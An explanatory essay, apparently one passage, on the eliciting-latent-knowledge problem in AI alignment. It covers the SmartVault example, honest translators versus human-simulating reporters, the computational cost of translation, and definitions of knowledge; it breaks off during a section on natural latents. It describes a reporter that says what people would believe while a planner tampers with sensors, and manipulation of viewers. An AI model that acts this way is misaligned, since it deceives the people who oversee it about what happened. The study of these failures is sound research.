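# Eliciting latent knowledge when translating a model's internal state takes heavy computation

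## Predictor, reporter and two ways of answering a question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their designers intend. A model that learns to predict the world may represent facts that never appear in its output. The problem is to train a system to state those facts truthfully in human language, even where no person could check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and standard example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies alignment mostly with theoretical arguments, published the work.

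### The SmartVault

The example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators against a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. One part of that system, the predictor, takes the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People rate how good the predicted videos are. Another model learns to predict these ratings, and a planner searches for an action sequence whose predicted video should be rated highly.

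The planner therefore optimizes what the camera will show. Suppose some sequence of actions lets a thief steal the diamond and makes the camera display a picture of it. The predicted video would look as good as the video from a plan that keeps the thief out, and the actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow.

More cameras would help somewhat, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on sensors, because a capable enough planner might find plans that fool all of them. A guard who visits the vault and writes a report is one more sensor, and in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself. Christiano and colleagues also dislike that the owner has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

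Their alternative uses the predictor's internal computation. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief will have tampered with it, the tampering must figure somewhere in that computation. A neural network turns its input into an output through many intermediate steps, and the numbers it computes at those steps are its activations. The predictor's activations for a given input make up its latent state. A reporter is a second component that reads this latent state and answers questions in human language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" In the simplest design, it is an extra output branch on the predictor's network, so it can use everything the predictor has already computed. If the reporter answers "no" when the video shows a diamond, the human judge can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

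Training a reporter requires a loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent then changes the network's adjustable numbers, its parameters, in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. But nobody can supply the desired answers for the plans that matter most, because people can't follow those plans.

The baseline strategy, the first one to try, is to train the reporter on easy questions and hope it also answers hard ones honestly. A weak AI operates the vault, clumsily enough that people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. It sometimes attempts tampering, but only in obvious ways. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels before answering questions about sophisticated plans. This could work because the predictor already has an understanding of the situation,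 and putting that understanding into words may well be the most natural way to answer. Researchers have since tried versions of the baseline on real language models.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

To see how the baseline could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor performs inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow means that one variable depends directly on another, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. In the SmartVault, the variables could be anything from "Is the diamond in the room?" to the voltage on a particular wire. It is easy to generate a random scenario from the net by drawing a value for each variable in turn, starting with those that no arrows point to. Inference is the reverse task of computing the probabilities of all the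 other variables once some have been observed. It can be very hard, because it amounts to finding the best explanations for the observations. Christiano and colleagues assume that the people who label the data also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables.

A direct translator converts the predictor's finished picture of the world into the variables that humans use. For instance, the predictor might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, looks up which of the human's values matches its location, and uses that value to answer the question.

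A human simulator extracts only the video and the actions from the latent state, works out what a human would believe after seeing them, and gives that belief as its answer.

Christiano's 2021 formula for an idealized human answer makes the difference exact:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question and ω the observations, which in the SmartVault are the footage (including the predicted part) and the list of actions. The letter s stands for a possible history of events, described in human terms, and O(s) is what one would observe if that history took place. P is the probability the human assigns to each history before seeing the observations, and it reflects both how things usually start out and how they usually develop. The bar means "given that", so P(s | O(s) = ω) keeps only the histories that would have produced exactly these observations and rescales their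 probabilities to add up to one. Answer turns the resulting probabilities into a reply in ordinary language. The human simulator computes this formula or approximates it as well as it can.

The intended answer comes from a different calculation:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The primes mark the predictor's versions of the same things, so s′ is a history in the predictor's terms. The new symbol, c, is the correspondence that translates the predictor's histories into human ones. Both formulas start from the same evidence and end with the same use of language. The first interprets the evidence with the human's model and the second with the predictor's, so only the second needs c.

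An example with invented numbers shows how much the two ways of answering can differ. Before seeing any video, the human assigns a probability of 0.98 to the diamond being in place and the camera working, 0.015 to the diamond being gone and the camera working, and 0.005 to the diamond being gone and the picture being faked. The human thinks nine in ten fakes have a visible flaw, so the 0.005 splits into 0.0045 for flawed fakes and 0.0005 for perfect ones.

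Now the planner proposes actions that put the camera into a flawless loop while a thief removes the diamond. The predicted video fits two kinds of history, one in which the diamond is in place (probability 0.98) and one in which the video is a perfect fake (0.0005). Rescaled so that the two sum to 1, the first has a probability of 0.98/0.9805, or about 99.95%, so the human simulator answers that the diamond is there. In the predictor's latent state, the camera is replaying old frames and the diamond is leaving in a bag. The direct translator converts this into "inside a robber's pack" and answers that the diamond is gone.

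If the thief had instead hung a crooked photograph in front of the lens, the video would fit only scenarios with a flawed fake. Both the human simulator and the direct translator would then report the theft. The only tampering in the baseline's training data is crude like this.

### What the labels can and cannot settle

The table gives both reporters' answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in four situations.

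| What happens | Human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays, camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft behind a crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a flawless loop | None: people can't tell | No | Yes |
| Diamond stays, but glare hides it and the labeller is sure it has gone | No (wrong) | Yes | No |

On the first two rows, the reporters agree with the labels and with each other, so they have exactly the same loss. The third row, where they disagree, is missing from the training set because nobody could label it reliably. Which reporter gradient descent would find therefore depends on something other than the data, such as which one is simpler or faster to compute, and translation can take more computation. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account of the problem, compares the outcome to a coin flip. This fairly describes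 the labels' effect, but a real training process may strongly favor one reporter.

The fourth row is worse because the human simulator has the lower loss there. If the labellers make a systematic error, one that could be predicted from what they saw, a simulation of them reproduces it and an honest reporter does not. Random errors raise the loss of both reporters by about the same amount. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had described much the same failure before ARC did, considered systematic errors the main obstacle for very capable systems.

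Christiano and colleagues are less worried about labelling errors and suggest several remedies. Penalizing an answer only when a human confidently judges it worse than some alternative removes the reward for copying arbitrary habits of phrasing. An AI critic can point out how the human might be mistaken, so that doubtful cases are dropped from the data. Learning from fewer examples also helps. If a reporter needs only 10,000 examples, any error rate well below one in 10,000 is acceptable, whereas a billion examples without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion. And if a few examples push training towards the simulator, it may be possible to find them by their unusual influence on the result and recheck or discard them.

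These are sketches, and the last one assumes that training would favour the honest reporter if the data were clean. ARC sets label errors aside because perfect labels would still leave the tie in the first two rows, and a method that broke the tie in favour of honesty would probably also work despite a few errors.

Christiano drew the same distinction earlier in 2021, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, where the two reporters appear as the "intended" and the "instrumental" model. A reader objected that humans set up the whole process, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer too. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly, but he argued that everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, which is enough to separate honesty from imitation in a clear case. His example was a model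 that reports "No one entered the datacenter" when an intruder entered, took control of the drives with the surveillance logs and edited out every trace.

### Proposals and counterexamples

The argument against the baseline is one round of a game that ARC uses as its research method. A "builder" proposes a training strategy. A "breaker" describes a situation in which it might fail, here a predictor and a human with different Bayes nets. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent or could not happen. If the builder can't show this, the story is a counterexample that rules out the strategy, even if it is unlikely.

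Christiano and colleagues set such a harsh standard because they worry that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also think the worst case may be easier to study, because dismissing a strategy on paper takes less time than implementing it. In an earlier post, *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure at 25–50%.

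The stories are unrealistic in that no large neural network is a tidy Bayes net, as ARC acknowledges. But ARC argues that some parts of a real network's reasoning probably resemble this kind of inference, and that a method which fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on messier reasoning. The builder therefore has to name some feature of real networks that the method exploits. A story can also be rejected if it is impossible. *My research methodology* describes one in which an AI predicts everything by simulating the world at a very low level, which is impossible because the computer running the simulation would have to simulate itself in full detail. A weaker version, in which the AI's model is merely lower-level than the human one or alien to it, avoided that objection. A counterexample establishes only that a strategy could fail, not how likely gradient descent is to produce the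 bad reporter in a real system.

The breaker also has to show a plain failure, which must meet three conditions. First, the model understands the question, for instance because it can predict how people would use the words in a wide range of hypothetical cases. Second, its answer is unambiguously wrong. This is true if the model says the diamond is still there after a thief has swapped it for a fake, but not if someone has replaced its carbon atoms one at a time over many years, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond is still there. Third, the model "knows" better, which is clearest when it correctly predicts an event's visible effects but denies that the event happened.

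A solution must also be competitive, meaning that it takes only a little more computation than training the predictor without the safeguard. The finished system should run about as fast as the original and predict about as well. The reason is partly economic, since somebody would deploy the system without the safeguard if honesty required much more computation. The requirement is important in the arguments because it excludes the otherwise natural idea of letting people study the predictor for as long as they need.

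### Narrow elicitation

ARC asks only for narrow elicitation, which means the reporter has to get an answer right only when it is unambiguous and already meaningful to a human. The reporter doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle borderline cases.

A predictor might represent a room as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that stays the same from one moment to the next. If someone asks whether the chair at 7:06 is the one from 7:05, the reporter should still be able to say yes, because "the same chair" is how a human explains why it looks the same. If somebody replaced the chair with a lookalike at 7:05, then "it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it" is plainly false, even if the replacement relied on physics that no human understands. The reporter doesn't have to explain the physics and may even attribute the event to chance, as long as it doesn't give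 that false answer.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems can keep people safe and free to think, those people can leave the hard questions about what to want until they are wiser. It is also rarely unclear whether someone is alive and unharmed, unless something has already gone wrong.

The main weakness of narrow elicitation is that it can miss manipulation. A ten-second advertisement, chosen with superhuman skill, might lead its viewer to decide five years later to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in between would look wrong to the viewer, and narrow elicitation would not flag it. ARC tentatively suggests comparing many advertisements that the viewer could just as easily have seen. In almost all of those alternatives the viewer never comes to care about paperclips, which shows that the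 actual outcome was a fluke or a trick. This comparison requires reliable answers about what would have happened otherwise, and ARC says getting them may be a further open problem. The case that narrow elicitation is sufficient is therefore much weaker than the case for starting with it.

Others described the underlying difficulty before ARC introduced the SmartVault. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the model in which the goal was defined. For example, a goal about temperature, defined in terms of moving atoms, has no obvious meaning in a quantum model without clearly defined atoms. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth observed that people care about things they infer and never directly observe, such as the happiness of strangers, and asked what those things correspond to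 in the world or in another model of it. ARC describes the core of its own problem in nearly the same terms, as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the second formula above, this means finding c.

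## What makes a translation hard, and what the model then counts as knowing

The correspondence c can be demanding in several ways. A direct translator may be long, meaning that it takes many bits to write down as a program (for a neural network, this depends mostly on how many parameters it has). It may be slow, meaning that it needs many steps to answer one question. It may also take a lot of computation to find, which for a trained reporter is mostly the computation used in training. A translator can be manageable on two of these measures and still be impractical because of the third.

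### Length, running time and search cost

A translator can be hard to find, slow to run or too long to store, and encryption shows that these are separate problems. Suppose a latent state includes a full record of what happened in the vault, encrypted with a 128-bit key that stays the same from one case to the next. A translator with the key written into it is fast and short, since the key adds only 128 bits, but anyone who has to guess the key may need 2^128 attempts, or about 3 × 10^38. With a good cipher, a nearly correct key works no better than a random one, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow either. Another translator tries every key until the record turns into readable text. This program is short and easy to write, but it would take far too long to run. A lookup table with an entry for every latent state would be fast but far too long to store.

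Even a simple question about a simple model with nothing hidden can take a long time to answer. A decision tree classifies an input by making a series of simple checks on its features, and people often call such models interpretable because anyone can follow the checks. But *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proves that a certain fixed question about decision trees is NP-hard. The question involves inputs that the tree classifies as positive and would still classify as positive if any single feature changed. Unless P = NP, no program can answer it for every tree in time that grows only as a fixed power of the tree's size. The theorem concerns the hardest cases and a question about the model itself, so it doesn't imply that the diamond's location is hard to read off.

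The amount of search required can be the only obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the history of testing whether a number is prime. The Fermat test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes a^n, and divides by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and almost all other numbers fail for most choices of a. A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

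A better test, due to Rabin and Miller, also checks square roots. Dividing 2^560 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and so does dividing 2^280, but 2^140 leaves 67, so 67 squared also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. This test is fast and only slightly longer than Fermat's, but nobody had one like it until the 1970s. The Alignment Research Center sees no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test, and notes that a learning process might find the Fermat test much more easily.

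### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life to make their argument about length and running time precise. The game, devised by John Conway, is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbors survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. In the example, this grid is the whole physical world.

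The predictor has learned these rules. Its latent state is a probability distribution over the trajectories (complete histories of every cell) that fit its observations.

Humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, never the individual cells. They explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. For example, an object of type D has a size of five and moves diagonally, while one of type E has a size of thirteen and moves in a straight line. "Stable" and "active" are catch-all categories for whatever people can't identify. Their physics consists of rough regularities, such as active regions emitting a D on 2% of steps.

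Suppose someone asks how likely an E is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the exact cell pattern for an E, checks each trajectory for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that contain it. The human simulator works out the block counts for each trajectory, infers what a human would believe after seeing those counts, and averages the results.

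The direct translator has to store every object's pattern cell by cell, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object. It must also compare every cell, so its running time grows proportionally too. The simulator stores only the rules for how objects behave. A larger object needs somewhat longer numbers to describe its size and speed, but the rules stay much the same.

The following numbers are invented. The translator needs 500 bits for its matching routine and one bit per cell for each of five objects, and it checks one cell per step. The simulator needs 4,000 bits for the human's rules, plus 50 bits for each binary digit in the object's size. It compares the counts with 2,000 possible object histories and spends one step per binary digit on each history. Both step counts are for a single trajectory.

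| Cells per object | Translator's length (bits) | Simulator's length (bits) | Translator's steps | Simulator's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4,350 | 100 | 14,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,500 | 4,700 | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,500 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 40,000 |

With small objects, the honest reporter is both shorter and faster than the simulator. At 10,000 cells it is more than ten times as long but still faster, and at a million cells it is both longer and slower. Realistic objects could be far larger. An earlier version of the example, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, uses a grid meant to resemble a camera looking at atoms, with blocks of 10^7 by 10^7 cells, so an object that filled one block would cover 10^14 cells.

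The comparison depends on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that extracting the counts from a trajectory takes little computation, although adding up a block means reading a million cells. This is reasonable if the simulator can reuse counts that the predictor has already computed for its forecasts. The comparison also depends on their assumption that people's observations become coarser as objects get larger. Otherwise, a large object would spread over many blocks and the simulator would have more counts to compare.

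The assumption about length seems weaker, because a large pattern may have a short description. For example, the glider, the five-cell pattern on which type D is based, is the smallest pattern that reappears in a new position after a few steps. A translator could store that description and search for the pattern instead of storing the cells. It would be shorter but slower, and for a pattern of a million cells the search could be infeasible. So the example shows that the obvious honest reporter can lose to the simulator, but not that every honest reporter must.

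The earlier version gives a separate reason to expect the simulator. A model that answers questions about objects already needs an accurate model of the world to make predictions and a model of human concepts to interpret the questions. The simulator connects the two through the observations, which takes very little extra code, while the direct translator needs a new mapping that the model has no other use for. By this argument, the simulator has an advantage even when objects are small, provided it can reuse those two models.

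The two reporters disagree about what the earlier version calls soup, a region of cells that keeps changing chaotically. Soup is normally recognizable because its cell count fluctuates. An adversary might build a soup that regulates its own count so that it looks like a solid wall, and then use it to get through the walls that protect something valuable. The human simulator would report a wall, whereas the direct translator would report soup. Honest answers can also sound absurd. People who have never heard of glider guns, patterns that emit gliders indefinitely, would hardly believe a report that a billion gliders are about to come out of some soup.

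Christiano and colleagues expect translations to grow in the same way outside the toy world. Suppose a predictor models a room using low-level physics, and a person asks how many people are in it. The translation may be short if the predictor represents the room with rigid bodies. It gets longer with molecules and longer still with atoms or fields, while the human's concept of a person stays the same. If the predictor's model has 10^13 variables, almost any answer may require looking at a great many of them. The researchers concede that this example isn't realistic and that the translation can't keep growing forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. Whether trained models organize the world so differently from people is a separate, largely empirical question.

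### Signs that a model knows better

If reading a fact out of the latent state takes a lot of computation, it isn't obvious that the predictor knows it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect to have one before somebody solves the problem. They rely on a list of signs that together make a strong case that a model gave the answer A even though it knew A′ was better.

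Some of these signs make the conditions for a plain failure more exact. The question must be about a definite thing in the world, Z, and the two answers must differ by much more than any reasonable uncertainty about Z. Z must also have visible effects that people roughly understand.

Other signs concern what the model does with Z. Some feature of its computation must be robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation must be part of why the model achieves a low loss. On the input in question, that feature must also give the model's output a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have in a world where A was right. In a discussion of these criteria, Christiano said more briefly that the model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss.

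In the SmartVault, the criteria easily cover the question "Is the camera showing the room?" The predictor forecasts an unchanging picture because the camera is replaying old frames, and the forecast would be different if it weren't. The criteria are less clear about the diamond. Once a flawless loop is running, the footage looks the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond. The diamond's location then makes no difference to the loss on that input, so on a strict reading the last criterion isn't met. ARC doesn't present any of the criteria as necessary, so this doesn't prove that the predictor doesn't know about the theft. In practice, the judge could also reject any plan that disables the camera. But if the owner wants to know what happened in the room while the loop was running, those facts may fall outside this notion of knowledge.

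A feature could meet all of the signs and still take an enormous amount of computation to translate into an answer in human terms.

### Three levels and L-knowledge

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, took up the question of cost and distinguished three levels of knowledge.

The most inclusive level counts as knowledge everything that one could infer from the predictor's activity with unlimited computation. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter must know how they fall, even if the predictor never worked it out. For safety, Demski doesn't mind a reporter that knows more than the predictor, but this one would have to simulate the world in arbitrary detail.

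In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment and assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model. In one of their examples, a drone and its operator receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone can tell which shapes produced them. They set aside the possibility that an AI might also draw better conclusions because it has more computation. Their main theorem is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Because the theorem doesn't depend on translation requiring heavy computation, the human simulator remains a threat even if inference requires none. Their framework doesn't cover what happens when the honest answer takes more computation than the simulated one.

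At Demski's intermediate level, a system knows only what is computationally accessible, meaning what a system not much different from the actual one could report. Demski gives the example of a book about SuperSort, an imaginary sorting algorithm that is faster than any real one. A programmer who owns the book knows how to write SuperSort in a practical sense because they can look it up when they need it, but a programmer who owns only an encrypted copy doesn't.

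The most restrictive level also requires the predictor to know what it knows. Demski imagines a person who believes that water is made of tiny demons but makes the same predictions as ordinary chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could give the chemical explanation, but the actual person is unaware of that. Demski suggests that deception requires such awareness, because a deceiver must know that an honest answer was available. Eliciting only this kind of knowledge might be enough to prevent deception, and it might also limit how hard the translator is to find. Demski has no formal version of this level.

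For the intermediate level, Demski offers a provisional definition. Take a yes-or-no fact X, and consider a program that reads an execution trace, which is a record of everything the predictor computed in a given situation. The program outputs two bits. The first indicates whether the program can decide X in this situation or is opting out. If it can decide, the second bit gives the value of X, and that value must be correct in every situation in which the program doesn't opt out. Let K be the program's length and T its running time. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a situation if there is such a program for which

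K + log T < L

and the first bit is "yes" in that situation. With logarithms to base 2, a program of 1,000 bits that runs for about a million steps scores roughly 1,000 + 20 = 1,020.

The opt-out bit is there because a predictor may know X in some situations but not in others, and no program could then be right in all of them. Dropping the bit and requiring a correct answer only in the current situation wouldn't work, because "always output 1" and "always output 0" are both tiny programs and one of them must be right. The definition also requires a program to be right every time it answers, so 95% accuracy isn't enough, although Demski mentions that one could relax this.

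### Testing the definition on the encrypted book

L-knowledge should count the readable copy of the SuperSort book and exclude the encrypted one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program for using the readable copy is 1,000,000 bits long and runs for 2^30 steps, so its score is 1,000,030. To use the encrypted copy, the program also needs a decryption routine and a loop that tries 128-bit keys until readable text appears. If these add 5,000 bits and the loop multiplies the running time by 2^128, the score rises to about 1,005,158.

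Most of this increase comes from the decryption routine, which would be just as long if the reader had the key. Searching through all the keys, which is impossible in practice, adds only 128. Writing the key into the program also adds 128, but to K. The definition therefore gives 2^128 steps of computation the same weight as sixteen extra characters of text.

Setting L between the two scores, at 1,002,000 for example, would be arbitrary, and it would also exclude any harmless, fast program that was a few thousand bits longer. A realistic translator might be a neural network with millions or billions of parameters. Any L large enough to admit it would also easily admit breaking a 128-bit cipher by brute force, so the definition doesn't exclude the case it was meant to exclude.

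Separate limits on length and running time would improve the definition. A limit of 2^60 steps, for example, would rule out the loop but not the program with the key written into it, which is short and fast but impossible to find. To exclude that program too, the definition would have to limit the computation needed to find a program. The program also fails if the key changes from case to case, because no single key works for every case.

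Demski noticed another loophole. A program can compute a fingerprint of the execution trace, opt out unless the fingerprint matches one particular situation, and output the correct bit for that situation. The program might take a few thousand bits, so for any realistic L the predictor would have L-knowledge of every yes-or-no fact about every situation.

Demski is willing to accept a definition that counts too much as knowledge, because a reporter that could state all of it would still reveal everything the predictor really knows. This is true, but someone would have to find that reporter. For every fingerprint program that outputs the correct bit, an equally short and fast one outputs the wrong bit, so neither K nor T distinguishes them. Demski acknowledges that, more generally, a translator may be easy to run but intractable to find.

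### Information that a limited reader can use

The same problem arises in information theory with encrypted messages. By Shannon's standard measure, mutual information, an intercepted message can contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans even if nobody could ever decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) proposes a measure that depends on what the reader can compute.

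Let V be the set of prediction rules the reader may use. Each rule f takes an input x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to every possible value y of the quantity Y that the reader wants to know. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here E is the average over cases and inf is the lowest value that rules in V can reach or approach. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader who sees no input. Usable information is the difference between them:

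I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be able to ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, the measure is the same as Shannon's.

For example, suppose the latent state contains two independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A reader with unlimited computation can work out Y from the state, gaining one bit of information. A reader who can only take a weighted sum of the flips and convert it into a probability can do no better than always predicting 50%, so the usable information is zero. If the network then computes whether the flips differ and stores the result, the usable information rises to one bit. By contrast, processing data can never increase Shannon's mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies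 usable information to the internal representations of neural networks and makes the same point about facts that a network encodes in a highly nonlinear form.

This seems to handle the encrypted book better than L-knowledge does. Xu and colleagues discuss a text encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher, and take V to be a class of language-processing functions. The encrypted text then contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. But this result holds only because the functions in V can't decrypt. If V contained every short, fast program, it would contain a decryption program with the secret key written into it. The definition uses the best rule in V, however hard it is to find, so the encrypted text would count as fully usable.

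In practice, researchers estimate usable information by training a rule on samples. Xu and colleagues prove that such estimates become accurate with enough samples if V isn't too complex, but the estimate they analyze uses the rule in V that fits the samples best. Training might never find a rule that depends on a secret key, and the estimate would then be near zero even though the usable information, as they define it, was high.

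Usable information has two further limitations as a definition of what the predictor knows. First, it includes information the predictor never uses. If the latent state contains a copy of the camera image, a reflection in a corner of it may reveal the thief to a good reader even if the predictor never took the reflection into account. Second, estimating usable information requires cases in which people know the true value of Y. In the SmartVault, these are the easy cases, where the human's belief matches the truth, so the latent state appears to contain exactly as much usable information about the belief as about the truth.

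*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents a related measure of how much structure, as opposed to unpredictable noise, an observer with limited computation can extract from data. By design, the measure doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, so a high value wouldn't indicate whether the extracted structure includes the diamond's location.

### Can the predictor's own complexity bound the translator's?

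Demski wanted a definition that accounts for how much computation translation takes, because ARC asks for a method that works even if the correct translation is arbitrarily complex. Demski argued that the problem is intractable if the translation's complexity has no limit, since training can only find reporters up to some level of complexity. A solution would therefore have to include an argument that translation can't require too much computation.

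Christiano replied that the translator can be arbitrarily complex in absolute terms but perhaps not relative to the predictor. If its complexity were always 0.1% of the predictor's, it would grow without limit as the predictor grew. A predictor with a trillion parameters, for example, might have a translator with a billion. Training the two together could then be barely harder than training the predictor alone.

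The hope depends on defining knowledge by use. If the predictor knows only what it actually uses to get a low loss, then, roughly,

complexity of translator ≤ complexity of the used part of the predictor + a term for the human's model

where the last term depends only on how complex the human's model is. Christiano offered this as a hope and gave no proof.

It gives the right result for the encrypted record in the vault. A predictor that used the record to improve its forecasts would normally have to decrypt it, so its parameters would contain the key and its activations would contain the readable text, which the translator could start from. If the predictor never decrypts the record, it doesn't use the record in its forecasts, and the record doesn't count as knowledge.

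The Game of Life is harder to reconcile with the bound. Christiano's reply concerned computational complexity, and the bound seems to hold for running time, because the predictor updates every cell at every step and a translator that reads each cell of an object once adds little. The bound appears to fail for length. The predictor consists of three short rules and a probability distribution over starting positions, and the human's model takes about 5,000 bits in the table above, but a translator for objects of a million cells takes about five million. Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life as an example of a predictor that is simple to describe but has an enormous number of parts.

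The bound on length might still hold in two ways. The predictor's distribution over starting positions might already describe the objects, in which case the translator could point to those descriptions. Alternatively, the translator could store no patterns and search for the one that usually causes the observations people associate with an E. That program would stay within the bound because it needs little more than the two models and a search loop, but its running time would be enormous because there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns of a million cells.

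The hope also requires the human's term to cover all the work between the facts the predictor uses and the answer to the question. Suppose the predictor represents the locations of the diamond and the vault's walls but has never checked whether the diamond is inside them. The translator then has to do that itself. This check is easy, but people can ask infinitely many questions, and some require arbitrarily long calculations. Christiano could reply that the predictor doesn't know the answers to those questions, because it never used them. That would limit what the reporter must say, but it would also let the reporter stay silent about what happens behind a perfect fake, unless those events affect the forecast in some other way.

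Even if the bound holds, it may not be enough, because a translator as complex as the used part of the predictor could nearly double the computation, and a competitive method can add only a little. The 0.1% figure was an illustration, and the inequality doesn't imply anything that small. A small translator may also be hard to find, just as the better primality tests were.

The Alignment Research Center later used those tests to describe a case that the bound does not prevent. Someone who has only the Fermat test might search for a large number that passes it and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a predictor might forecast reassuring footage through a computation that gives the same result whether the diamond is safe or the sensors have been compromised. A planner that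 searched for reassuring forecasts could then end up tampering with the sensors, even though nothing in the predictor distinguished the two situations.

In some sense this predictor doesn't know about the tampering and couldn't report it honestly. A loss function that rewards honest answers wouldn't help, because gradient descent can't learn a distinction that no efficient program can draw. If a model knows only what it uses, the reporter has no latent knowledge to elicit here, and one could say that the method hasn't failed. The Alignment Research Center rejects that defense while the concept of knowledge is so vague, since the plan would be just as dangerous either way. The case remains hypothetical, because good primality tests exist and the center knew of no other function whose output could arise in two clearly different ways that no known efficient program could tell apart.

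## Whether translation has to be expensive

The hard case assumes that the correspondence c is long, slow or hard to find, which may not be true of real predictors. If a network trained on real-world data learns variables for diamonds, people and cameras, a direct translator mostly just needs to read them.

### Concepts that different minds might share

One reason to expect such variables is the natural abstraction hypothesis. As Wentworth explains in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an abstraction usually summarizes the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. For example, someone computing a planet's pull on a distant moon needs the planet's mass and position but not the arrangement of its rocks. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries like this, and that many different kinds of mind converge on roughly the same ones.

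Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same world. They make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Each hidden variable must fully account for the connection between the observables:

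P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. It means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. A further condition, redundancy, requires that either observable alone be enough to work out the hidden variable:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Here H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The theorem is that Alice's variable is a function of every mediating variable Bob could use if and only if Alice's variable is a natural latent.

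The "if" part holds because all the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is part of that information, since it can be worked out from either observable. For the "only if" part, the mediation condition allows Bob to use X₁ as the hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too, which makes it redundant.

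Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let Bob's variable be the exact bias and Alice's be whether heads came up in at least half of the first batch. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly for Bob. Redundancy holds only approximately for Alice, because the second batch usually but not always reveals the first batch's majority. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. In the approximate version of the theorem, the errors add up as follows:

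H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_mediation + 2 · ε_redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

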